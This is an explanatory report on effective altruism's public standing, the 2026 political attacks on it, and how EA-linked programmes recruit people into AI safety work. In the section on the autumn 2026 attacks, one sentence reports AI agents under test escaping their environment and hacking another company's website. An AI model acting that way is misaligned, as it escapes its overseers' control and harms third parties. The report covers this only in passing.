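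Other answers in the 2024 survey suggest the approval is shallow. The researchers asked half the sample whether it was possible and morally good for most Americans to give 10 per cent of their income to help people in poor countries. More people disagreed than agreed, and strong disagreement was more than three times as common as strong agreement, though the question was worded more bluntly than any real pledge. The researchers also estimated that 69 per cent of adults would be more supportive of donations to cancer research than of donations to global health.

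Approval of the description fell slightly between the two Pulse surveys, mostly because some people moved from positive to neutral. It fell from 73 to 67 per cent among Democrats and from 59 to 50 per cent among Republicans. Republican support for the idea had therefore begun to fall well over a year before a Republican administration began to attack it. Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults liked the description more than average but were less likely to have heard of EA.

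### The attacks of autumn 2026

Singer traces the administration's hostility to a series of alarms about AI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company's website. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that researchers there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

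The attacks began almost at once. On 15 September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had targeted EA that week. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in posts promoting AI.

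The best-known of these came from the Pentagon, which posted the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X over a picture of President Trump saluting. In the accompanying text, the Pentagon promised that the United States would go on dominating AI. The secretary of war called effective altruism "defective altruism", according to the Economist leader in Hindustan Times.

In the last full week of September, a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its writers called the movement catastrophist, globalist and cultish, and said it conflicted with the administration's economic and nationalist agenda, according to the Spanish news agency EFE, which cited Axios. AFP reports that they also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families".

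Allies of the administration joined in. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, said groups tied to EA belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism. The New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult".

The line about shrimp is a caricature with some basis. Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare, and The Economist lists it among the movement's major concerns. But animals of every kind received only about a tenth of the money Moore counted for 2025, while global health received half. The Economist makes the complaint more carefully, arguing that effective altruists count everyone's suffering equally, so their calculations give little weight to particular duties such as looking after one's own family.

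Some criticism came from the left. In The New Republic, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding wealth. Administration officials make almost the opposite complaint, accusing effective altruists of obstructing the AI industry.

Forlini reports another objection, that the attacks distract from growing public concern about AI. The polling fits this, though it can't show what officials intended. In 2024 Americans agreed more with a statement that advanced AI could seriously endanger humanity, and might need regulation or a pause, than with either of two alternatives. An estimated 73 per cent would agree with it more strongly than with speeding up AI development. Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk about equally important. An official who wants faster development may therefore find it easier to attack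 a movement that hardly anyone can describe than a worry that much of the public shares.

The Economist made EA its cover story at the start of October, under the headline "Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea". It took the attacks on the movement as a sign of its influence, and said the administration's portrayal of effective altruists as undemocratic, cultish fanatics was too crude. It praised them for predicting how fast AI would improve. But it warned that people who claim to act for billions of others may come to disregard the rights and opinions of the individuals around them, and that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with AI.

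### How effective altruists replied

Singer replied twice. In his column, he wrote that he at first thought the Pentagon's post was satire, and asked how an administration that had set up a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists don't care about people, but it barely addresses the dispute over AI, which he says provoked the attacks.

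In his other, bolder reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) compared Trump's approval rating of minus 26 with the "majority support" that he said the movement enjoys among people familiar with its tenets. He cited a briefing in The Economist for this support. The 65 to 70 per cent in the 2025 Pulse survey would support his claim for that year, but the comparison with Trump is misleading. Nearly every American has an opinion of the president, and his rating is the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove. The equivalent figure for EA would be between plus 37 and plus 50, but only among the 1 or 2 per cent of the public who can explain it. Singer also quoted The Economist's headline as an endorsement but left out the line beneath it, where the magazine called the movement "admirable, but dangerous".

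CEA's Zachary Robinson gave a milder response, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that effective altruists could better explain how they handle hard trade-offs. He saw the scrutiny as a reason to open up, because people had become curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". CEA was also still short of communications staff.

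### Whether the attention has made the movement better known

No pollster appears to have published a survey of awareness since the attacks began. The latest available figures, from 2025, predate all of this publicity by more than a year. After the first Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities planned at least three more in the United States and has published one of them.

There is no comparable figure for any other country, though Rethink Priorities has said it would be interested in running Pulse abroad if someone paid for it. EA has attracted attention outside America. On 27 November the French magazine Le Grand Continent published a long explainer, *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026), which introduces EA as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

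The coverage of FTX is the nearest precedent, and it suggests that few people may learn what effective altruism is even from heavy coverage. But most of those reports were about a cryptocurrency fraud and mentioned EA in passing, if at all, whereas in 2026 the movement itself was the target and the Pentagon put its name in a slogan. Many more people will have seen the phrase, so the share who say they have heard of EA could easily jump, while the share who can explain it rises much less.

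A new survey of the same size should be able to detect a doubling in the share of people who can explain EA, from 1.5 to 3 per cent, but not a rise to 1.7 per cent. With 5,600 respondents, the sampling error on a share of 1.5 per cent is about 0.3 percentage points either way, before any allowance for weighting. The coders would also have to decide how to classify a respondent who writes only that effective altruists are the people the Pentagon was attacking. If they treat that answer as they treated mentions of FTX, they will count some people as highly aware who know of the movement only from its opponents.

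## How the movement brings people into AI safety work

A person can now go from first hearing about AI risk to a job in AI safety with help from half a dozen organisations, most of which charge nothing because donors cover the cost. The usual stages are a student group or podcast, a short course, career advice, a longer course, a fellowship, perhaps a grant, and then a job. Some people skip stages or take them in a different order. The example of Ruth, an invented computer science student, will show how the stages connect.

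### First contact

Ruth might first hear the ideas at a student meeting. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a 2026 report from the University of Pennsylvania, describes one where Hazem Hassan, an engineering student who had revived the university's effective altruism club, spoke to newcomers. He told them that training a guide dog for one blind American cost about $40,000 in 2013. Surgery for trachoma, an eye disease, cost under $20 in Africa, so the same money could keep 2,000 people from going blind.

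Hassan himself turned to AI later. He had meant to become an entrepreneur and give his income away, until he read a study in which even sceptical forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6 per cent, or about one in 13. He reasoned that a career would be worth it if it moved the odds to one in 13.1. Hardly anyone could expect to do that alone, because it is a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, nearly 600 times what one extra worker achieved in the invented calculation earlier.

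When Hassan arrived at Penn, the club's online chat was empty. By 2024 its organisers had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety". A club that succeeds in recruiting for AI safety can easily lose the people who run it. Kairos, which trains students to start AI safety groups at their universities, has a similar problem. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours' guide to careers in bringing people into the field, most of its trainees so far have gone into research instead.

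The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funds some of the student groups. Crystal Lin, who co-led the University of Toronto group, told 34th Street Magazine that CEA gave it "a bunch of grant money" and mentors she found too eager to win converts. She thought the ideas interesting but quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental".

Some students meet the movement even earlier. In 2022 the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants, offered them scholarships of up to $50,000 and held a summer programme in Berkeley. The money came from Coefficient Giving and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. One of the teenagers, Evan Osgood, now researches attacks on language models at Penn. Another, who asked the magazine for a pseudonym, said that three men at the camp had challenged her feminist beliefs, one of them until she cried. She kept her distance from the movement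 afterwards.

Nobody knows how many people leave like this, because organisers rarely have a way to contact someone who came once and didn't return. 80,000 Hours admits that such people are hard to survey, but thinks few give up on AI safety after one bad impression.

Far more people come across the subject online. 80,000 Hours had 6.6 million website visits in 2024, and its first long video on AI, about a scenario in which the technology escapes human control by the end of the decade, had 5.1 million views within a few months. The organisation spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships between 2023 and mid-2025. It then found that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it had hoped, and cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. In May 2026, Penguin Random House published a new edition of its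 career guide, with two new chapters on AI.

In its strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) says it most wants to reach English speakers aged 18 to 45 who are "unusually high in ability" and open to thinking impartially about doing good. Most visitors use only the website. In 2024 the organisation received one application for career advice for every 700 visits.

### A first course

Ruth will probably next take a course from BlueDot Impact, which began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. According to its *About us* page, it has trained over 10,000 people and raised $71 million. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year.

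Someone new to AI safety can start with a free 90-minute course from BlueDot. Most people then take *AGI Strategy*, which covers where AI is heading and what might make it go well. BlueDot's main courses are also free. They take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks, and students work through them online in groups.

### One-to-one advice

Ruth could also apply to talk to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, but this is one of the hardest steps to get through. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, or about one call for every seven applications. In 2020 it held nearly one for every three. It has since become more selective, and it had only four advisers at the end of 2025. It has also built a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls and explore jobs.

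People who get a call discuss their plans and may receive recommendations and introductions to people in the field. The advice is free, and 80,000 Hours names Coefficient Giving as its main funder. People who had calls in 2024 rated their usefulness 6 out of 7 on average, though this excludes everyone 80,000 Hours turned away. High Impact Professionals, a smaller organisation for people already established in a career, estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025.

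### How 80,000 Hours compares careers

An adviser would probably start with the problem's scale, neglectedness and tractability, which together give a rough value for one more worker. Three further considerations depend on Ruth herself:

- **Personal fit:** how well suited she is to the job. This can matter a great deal, because 80,000 Hours thinks a few people often account for a large share of what a field achieves.
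- **Career capital:** the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that would make her more useful later. *How to make your career plan* (2023), an episode of 80,000 Hours' audio guide, divides a career into exploring, building this capital and then using it. It recommends a plan A, a plan B and a fallback, plan Z.
- **Counterfactual impact:** what would happen if she didn't take the job. If someone almost as good would take it instead, she adds little by accepting.

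Suppose Ruth has offers in AI safety research and pandemic prevention. She finds AI research a struggle, but she has spent two summers modelling epidemics and is very good at it.

| Units of good per year (invented) | AI safety research | Pandemic prevention |
|---|---|---|
| An average worker | 10 | 4 |
| Ruth's output compared with the average | 0.8 times | 2.5 times |
| Ruth | 8 | 10 |
| The next-best applicant in the same job | 7 | 6 |
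| Difference if Ruth takes the job | 1 | 4 |

AI is the more important problem in this example, since an average worker does two and a half times as much good on it as on pandemics. But Ruth is so much better suited to pandemic work that it is the better choice for her, and its advantage grows once she allows for who would replace her. The last row probably understates her contribution in both jobs, because the applicant she displaces will usually do something useful elsewhere.

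Career capital could reverse the result. If two years of AI research raised Ruth's output in that field from 0.8 to 1.5 times the average, she would then do 15 units of good a year, compared with 10 in pandemic work.

The example also depends on the two problems being fairly close in importance. 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores showed a thousandfold gap between AI risk and health in poor countries, which no realistic difference in fit could make up for. A person who believes those scores will mostly use fit to choose between jobs within AI safety. Even so, 80,000 Hours says not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

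It also tells people not to stay with a skill just because they have spent years on it. In its newsletter, 80,000 Hours gives the example of high school students who want to use their biology because they did well in an international olympiad. The olympiad is a poor reason to choose biology, though it might well be the right career for such a student. The newsletter's writer was a professional editor, mostly on religion and medieval history, before moving to AI safety.

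80,000 Hours recommends field-building, though it warns that helping to run a fellowship does less for a career outside AI safety than publishing research or working for a senator. It thinks field-building is badly neglected because so many qualified people prefer research and policy, and that one organiser can help many others into the field.

80,000 Hours uses BlueDot as its main example. It reports that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot had then reached were working full-time in AI safety. If BlueDot's courses made each of them only 10 per cent more likely to join the field, about 910 of every 1,000 would have joined anyway, and the other 90 would have joined because of the courses. 80,000 Hours rounds this to nearly 100 careers, from a team that then had seven people.

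The 10 per cent is an assumption, but BlueDot's own estimate for an earlier course is somewhat higher. By 2024, 123 people from its 2022 course were working roughly full-time on AI safety, 18 of whom had been doing so when the course began. BlueDot judged that 20 of the 123, or 16 per cent, wouldn't have been in the field without the course. That estimate relies partly on what the graduates said, and people who enjoyed a course may give it too much credit.

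### Specialised courses and fellowships

If Ruth chooses AI, she can take BlueDot's 30-hour *Technical AI Safety* course, which covers current methods and their gaps. It assumes she knows roughly how developers train language models. A student more interested in politics could take *Frontier AI Governance* instead. Students can also attend in-person bootcamps such as ML4Good, which teaches about 20 people at a time for nine days. It looks for applicants who have already taken a BlueDot or university course or done something similar. Participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it.

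The next stage is a fellowship, similar to a short apprenticeship. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), now one of the leading fellowships, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. It pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies and research groups, and gives them a research manager to keep their projects on track. According to MATS, each fellow in the cohort starting in January 2027 receives a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing time, and free housing, food and travel.

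Getting into MATS takes months. Ruth would have had to apply by 6 September 2026, with two references, written answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for hands-on research who pass this stage take one or two more assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, and then rank the mentors they want to work with. The mentors review the applications, often interview applicants, and rank them. MATS then matches the two sets of rankings and sends offers in November. It encourages rejected applicants to reapply and says it often accepts people who have applied several times.

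Policy fellowships are for people who want to work in or around government. GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went in 2025.

AI safety fellowships mostly train researchers. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a workspace for the field, estimated that about 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship at the same time.

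MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Figures like this depend on who replies. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) summarises an earlier survey in which 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those MATS had asked. If none of the others were doing alignment work, the true share would have been about 36 per cent. It was probably well above that, since people ignore surveys for many reasons, but alumni who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

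A high share also doesn't show how much difference the fellowship made, because MATS selects people who already want to work in AI safety and are good at it. Many of them would have entered the field without it.

### Grants and jobs

A fellowship lasts only a few months, and people may need financial support afterward until they find a job. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, and up to $20,000 for small projects. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants of all kinds.

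Ruth might then find a job on 80,000 Hours' job board, which published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful the board was and learned of about 181 new placements. According to its *Half-year update*, people who came through the board made up about a fifth of the best candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers. 80,000 Hours also found that the board was sending more weak candidates than the year before.

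80,000 Hours also searches for candidates for employers. It carried out 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and knew of 24 people whose hiring it had at least partly influenced. That is about one for every 20 searches, though some placements may have come later or gone unreported. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in its database.

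BlueDot's claim that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months is harder to interpret. A quarter of the 10,000 people it has trained would be 2,500, yet its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, puts the entire full-time workforce trying to make AI go well at two to three thousand. The 25 per cent must include work other than full-time AI safety, or be a share of fewer than 10,000 people. The earlier figure of nearly 1,000 out of 7,000, or about 14 per cent, is a better guide to how many of its students reach the field.

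### The 2025 turn to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept producing articles and interviews on many others. In April 2025, it decided to focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI). *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gave several reasons for the change. Companies might soon build AGI, and governments had yet to settle the laws and norms that would apply to it, so people could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few researchers and writers to cover AI properly alongside everything else.

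It kept its older articles online but largely stopped writing new ones on subjects unrelated to AI. It became more selective about listing other jobs on its job board and put less effort into building the effective altruism community. The change was smaller for its advisers, because they already gave priority to people interested in AI.

The announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it didn't consider either more likely than not. The revision weakens the case for rushing, but a decade is still a short time for a student. If AGI may arrive within ten years, Ruth can't safely spend most of them building career capital. Someone who thinks AGI is 30 years away should advise her quite differently.

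80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might not pay off. It acknowledged that other problems would become more neglected as a result, which by its own method makes each extra person working on them somewhat more valuable. It pointed to Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good as alternatives, and suggested that someone might start a career service for nuclear security or for the parts of biosecurity that have little to do with AI.

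### What counts as a career change

For years 80,000 Hours measured its success mainly by counting "significant plan changes". *New definition of a significant plan change* set out the rules in 2015. A person had to say that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career in a way they thought would increase the good they did over their lifetime. They also had to name the old and new paths and say what had changed their mind.

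Moving from academia to politics counted, as did switching from maths to economics, or keeping the same career but giving away an extra 10 per cent of income. Deciding that a different problem was more important didn't count unless the person also changed their work or their donations. Because the count was of intentions, it could include a student years before they started the new career, even if they never started it.

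80,000 Hours knew that its count of plan changes didn't measure impact. It planned to estimate the average value of a change every year or two, allowing for changes that would have happened anyway, and multiply that value by the number of changes. By November 2016 it had counted 1,854 changes, according to its *End of year update on plan changes* (2016).

80,000 Hours later adopted a stricter test. A person had to have taken a different job or degree course, with at least a 30 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so without the organisation. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said it had increased their impact, and 266 of them, about a quarter, passed this test. Staff considered 19 of those the most impressive.

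80,000 Hours now says that over 3,000 people have told it they significantly changed their plans and expect to do more good as a result. It also claims to have "supported over 1,000 people" in moving their careers to AI safety, through advice, research and other resources, but it doesn't define "supported" alongside the figure. The word could cover someone whom an adviser introduced to their future employer, or someone who had already decided to move and found a few articles useful. The figure of 1,000 is plausible as a count of people it helped, but much too high as a count of people who would otherwise be doing something else, if the proportions in the 2022 survey are any guide.

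Adding the organisations' totals together could also count some people more than once. 80,000 Hours claims over 1,000 people, BlueDot has nearly 1,000, and three-quarters of the roughly 450 fellows MATS had trained by early 2026 would be about 340. Together that is over 2,300, or most of the field by Erwan's estimate. But all three could count someone who read 80,000 Hours' career guide, took BlueDot's course and then did MATS.

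### Recruiting without effective altruism

Ruth could now go through most of these stages without seeing the words "effective altruism". BlueDot leaves the term out of its home page and its account of its history, and MATS leaves it out of its application page. 80,000 Hours introduces its newsletter in terms of AI risk and careers with a positive impact. MATS has advertised on the effective altruism forum, where *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* appeared, but also on a mailing list for language-technology researchers, many of whom have probably never heard of the movement. Some universities also have AI safety groups separate from their effective altruism clubs.

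80,000 Hours is more open about the connection. It describes itself as part of both the effective altruism and AI safety communities, but says its audience is much wider than the effective altruism community. Arden Koehler, who directs its website, wrote after the 2025 change that effective altruist values were still "a really important part of the strategy". She described helping people into AI work as a "proxy for the good", meaning the best available way to pursue a broader aim.

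Leaving the movement out has advantages, since few people know it and some of those who do dislike it. People inside 80,000 Hours who want to keep teaching its ideas argue that little is known about what will make advanced AI go well. A plan that looks helpful now may turn out to be useless or harmful, so the field needs people who can judge for themselves and change course. It will also face unfamiliar moral questions, such as whether AI systems could have rights. And because AI attracts so much money, hype and political power, people may need a community that rewards them for doing the right thing when another choice would pay better. Effective altruism already asks its members to reason explicitly about what does the most good, and these supporters think building a new movement would take too long.

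80,000 Hours applies a similar argument to jobs at AI companies, where an employee could accidentally do a lot of harm. Someone who took such a job because they had learned that AI safety was important might well make things worse if they had never learned to ask whether a particular project helped.

One objection from colleagues and others who discussed the argument was that the field now has more settled plans, especially in areas such as controlling the supply of chips, so newcomers have less to work out for themselves. Another was that people no longer need effective altruism to persuade them that AI is dangerous. One person doubted that teaching the concepts did much on its own, and thought the material worked mainly by attracting people who already thought that way. If so, dropping it would take away one way of finding such people but would hardly change how anyone else reasons.

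The claim that a moral community keeps people honest is the weakest part of the case, because Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's most celebrated members when he committed fraud. The point about uncertainty is stronger, because it would hold even if the movement's members were no more virtuous than anyone else. But a good course could teach people to question whether their work helps, without introducing them to effective altruism.

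## How much of the AI safety field came through effective altruism

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, and nobody knows how many of them effective altruism brought in. Surveys and insiders' impressions suggest it was the main route into the field until about 2022. Most people now in the field have probably joined since then, and much less is known about them.

### Counting the workforce

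The 1,100 figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth on the effective altruism forum. He put the field at about 400 people in 2022. In a later forum thread, *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, he counts 600 people in technical work and 500 in other work, mostly policy, governance and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time on AI safety count as one. 80,000 Hours says the field grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, but it takes the 2025 figure from McAleese, so it isn't an independent check.

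McAleese listed every organisation he could find that does significant work on the safety of advanced AI, 70 of them technical and 45 not, and estimated how many people at each one do that work. His count misses anyone who studies AI safety at a place that doesn't describe itself as working on it, which is common in universities. It also includes some people who mostly work on other things. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told him it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 he had listed. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people he had listed there fitted his definition.

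Safety staff at the AI companies are even harder to count. McAleese lists about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, a March 2026 column by Parmy Olson, gives 373 for those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The companies had refused to give Olson numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Its broad definition included people who keep AI products secure, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, and outsiders who hunt for bugs. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none offered a better one. Replacing McAleese's 105 with the 373 would bring his total to nearly 1,400.

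An even broader definition makes the field far larger. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* describes a Georgetown University study that put AI safety at 2 per cent of all AI research, or about 30,000 papers in five years. The 300 technical workers McAleese counted in 2022 would each have had to write 20 papers a year to produce that many. The Georgetown researchers deliberately looked beyond existential risk, so most of the people who wrote those papers can't be on McAleese's list.

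His total may already be out of date, since about 2,000 research fellows are due to train in 2026 and BlueDot's chief executive estimates that the field has two to three thousand full-time workers.

### Where the 60 per cent comes from

80,000 Hours reports that when Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent named a particular field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026), the original source of the figure, reports a slightly different result. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds such projects.

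Bergal's team ran the survey in 2023 and got answers from 329 people. Some worked at AI companies or safety organisations, while others were early in their careers and only seemed likely to work on global catastrophic risks. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers without giving them options to choose from, and some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

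The 60 per cent therefore describes the reach of one funder's grants, which is different from the reach of effective altruism. It counts people who named MATS, which doesn't present itself as an effective altruist programme, if the team was funding it at the time. It leaves out people who named only a book by Peter Singer. The answers Bergal lists can be sorted by their connection with the movement instead:

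| Influence | Times named |
|---|---|
| EA organisations, events and authors: 80,000 Hours (66), CEA's conferences (38), MacAskill (17), Singer (14), Ord (12), the EA Forum (11), CEA itself (6), Rethink Priorities (5) | 169 |
| University groups, whether for EA or AI safety | 82 |
| Rationalist writing and websites: Yudkowsky (37), Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong (15), the blogger Scott Alexander (9) | 61 |
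| Bostrom's writing (12) and the Future of Humanity Institute (9) | 21 |
| Funders: Open Philanthropy (14), the FTX Future Fund (7) | 21 |
| AI safety programmes: Redwood Research and its bootcamps (9), MATS (6), an online course (5) | 20 |

The table leaves out a few smaller or unclear answers. Each person could name up to four influences, so the 169 mentions in the first row came from at least 66 people, the number who named 80,000 Hours, and at most 169. So between a fifth and a half of the sample named something that plainly belongs to effective altruism. Including university groups could raise the upper limit to about three-quarters, if all of them were effective altruism groups and nobody who named one also named anything in the first row. Some of them were certainly AI safety groups, but Bergal doesn't say how many.

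AI safety's own programmes come last in the table, partly because of timing. Bergal warns that the answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, when programmes such as MATS were new or didn't exist yet. They would probably rank much higher in a survey today.

### Other surveys of the field

The same funder ran a similar survey in late 2020. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was by invitation only, and that most of those invited were people the funder or its advisers already knew and thought would do a lot of good. Of the 217 who answered, most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which includes more than AI safety. When they divided credit among the few largest influences on them, about 40 per cent went to organisations, 30 per cent to individuals they had dealt with, 15 per cent to books and other writing, and 10 per cent to groups and discussion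 forums. Four university groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received roughly half of the credit given to groups.

The large share of credit given to particular people suggests that a programme often works by introducing someone to the right person. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that he probably owed his job to a conversation in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. They were at a retreat for student AI safety groups. It is hard to divide the credit between Shlegeris and whoever organised the retreat.

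Personal contacts also came top in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. When asked what had most improved their ability to do good, 38.7 per cent of respondents chose personal contacts, 37.1 per cent the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6 per cent effective altruism groups. Personal contacts were also the most common answer to what had harmed respondents' involvement in the movement, at 13.2 per cent. But the survey can't measure what share of the AI safety field came through effective altruism, because nearly everyone who takes it already has some connection with the movement. Its career questions don't help much either, because a respondent who is pursuing research could be studying malaria or farm animals.

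The best-known survey of AI safety researchers themselves has a similar problem. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by about nine to one, and 18 per cent were helping to lead an organisation. It covers their personalities, politics and opinions about the field, but not how they got into it. Their answers to that question would have exaggerated the importance of the rationalists and effective altruists, because nearly all of them had found the survey through a post on LessWrong, and a computer science professor who never visits the site had almost no chance of taking part.

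### Why claimed successes outnumber real ones

Coefficient Giving's 2023 sample is probably skewed the same way. Bergal says her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. People who got into AI safety without those organisations were less likely to receive the survey. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, which may have made them think of programmes it funds. Her team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data, but the published figure of 60 per cent is uncorrected.

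Several programmes can also claim the same person. Neel Nanda, who now does safety research at Google DeepMind, discovered effective altruism and LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. He later went to a rationalist summer camp, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a call with 80,000 Hours. He then did three AI safety internships instead of going into finance. Any of these programmes could reasonably list him as a success. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 user survey, 59 per cent of respondents said that CEA had also influenced their career plans. This overlap helps explain how 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS can together claim more than twice as many people as McAleese counted in the field.

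Many people would also have joined anyway. Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a grant and a fellowship had jump-started his career, but that he would probably have entered the field eventually without them. His colleague Catherine Brewer thought being around people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had brought her into the field perhaps six months sooner.

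Programmes' claims can be far from their real effect. Suppose 100 people join AI safety in a year, and each programme counts every participant who says it helped.

| Programme | Successes it claims |
|---|---|
| Student groups | 70 |
| Career advice | 50 |
| Online course | 80 |
| Fellowship | 50 |
| **Total** | **250** |

The average recruit appears in two and a half of these counts. Suppose also that 60 of the 100 would have joined without any of the programmes. The programmes together then added 40 people to the field, and although they all reported honestly, the total of 250 overstates their effect more than sixfold.

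Even if each programme counts only the people who wouldn't have joined without it, the counts still don't add up properly. Suppose 20 of the 40 needed just one programme. Another 15 needed two, perhaps the course to get them interested and the fellowship to get them a job. Both programmes can truthfully count all 15, which adds 30 to the total. The last five would have joined through either of two programmes, so neither can count them. The counts total 50, although only 40 people were added.

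The programmes may also have helped some of the other 60 start sooner. If all 60 began six months early, that would add 30 years of work. Forty additional people who each stay for ten years would add 400 years. Earlier starts therefore matter much less than new people, unless the important work has to happen within the next few years.

Programmes can also put people off. Rose admits that the 2020 survey mostly captured success stories, because people the movement had driven away completely wouldn't have been invited. If 10 people in the example had turned away from AI safety because of a bad experience, the real gain would be 30, not 40.

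A fellowship could measure its effect better by comparing the applicants it only just accepted with those it only just rejected, since the two groups should be very similar at the start. If 70 per cent of the accepted group and 50 per cent of the rejected group were working in AI safety three years later, the fellowship could reasonably take credit for about 20 of every 100 fellows working in the field. It would still have to check that the rejected applicants hadn't gone to a similar fellowship. None of these surveys made such a comparison, so they show which programmes people remember and value, but give little evidence of how many people the programmes added to the field.

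### Working in AI safety without the label

Some people who came through effective altruism now describe themselves only as working in AI safety. Others in the field never had any connection with the movement. Both groups are hard to count, but the second has clearly grown. Bergal's impression is that before 2023 many more of the people doing useful work in the field had come to it through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly.

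Harvard is a small example of the change. When Gabriel Wu arrived as a first-year student, someone gave him a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Harvard had no formal AI safety group, so he joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about such risks. He later ran the Harvard AI Safety Team, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Kaufman started out in a reading group the team ran, and made most of his close friends there. He does not mention effective altruism in his account of how he got into the field.

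By 2023 people in effective altruism were openly discussing whether the movement and the AI safety community should separate. That year Justen, Base and Li, who worked for CEA, helped survey AI safety experts ahead of a meeting of the movement's leaders. One of the main questions was how effective altruism and AI safety should relate. Only 19 of the 54 experts replied.

People may have dropped the label for several reasons. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud made it embarrassing, and anyone who wanted a job in the Trump administration in the autumn of 2026 had an obvious reason not to mention it. Others may have stopped using it because their colleagues all work on AI and the label now conveys little about them.

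Surveys are harder to compare when people drop the effective altruism label. Someone who joined an effective altruism group in 2019, moved into AI safety and later dropped the label may stop answering the EA Survey, but would still name the group if Coefficient Giving asked about influences. Only Coefficient Giving's survey would then count them as an AI safety worker who came through effective altruism, even though their route into the field hadn't changed. This may explain some of the fall in EA Survey responses between 2022 and 2024, but the survey can't show how much.

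Someone like Ruth, the invented student who goes through BlueDot and MATS without ever seeing the words "effective altruism", wouldn't take the EA Survey. But she would be part of Coefficient Giving's 60 per cent if she named either programme, because Coefficient Giving funds both.

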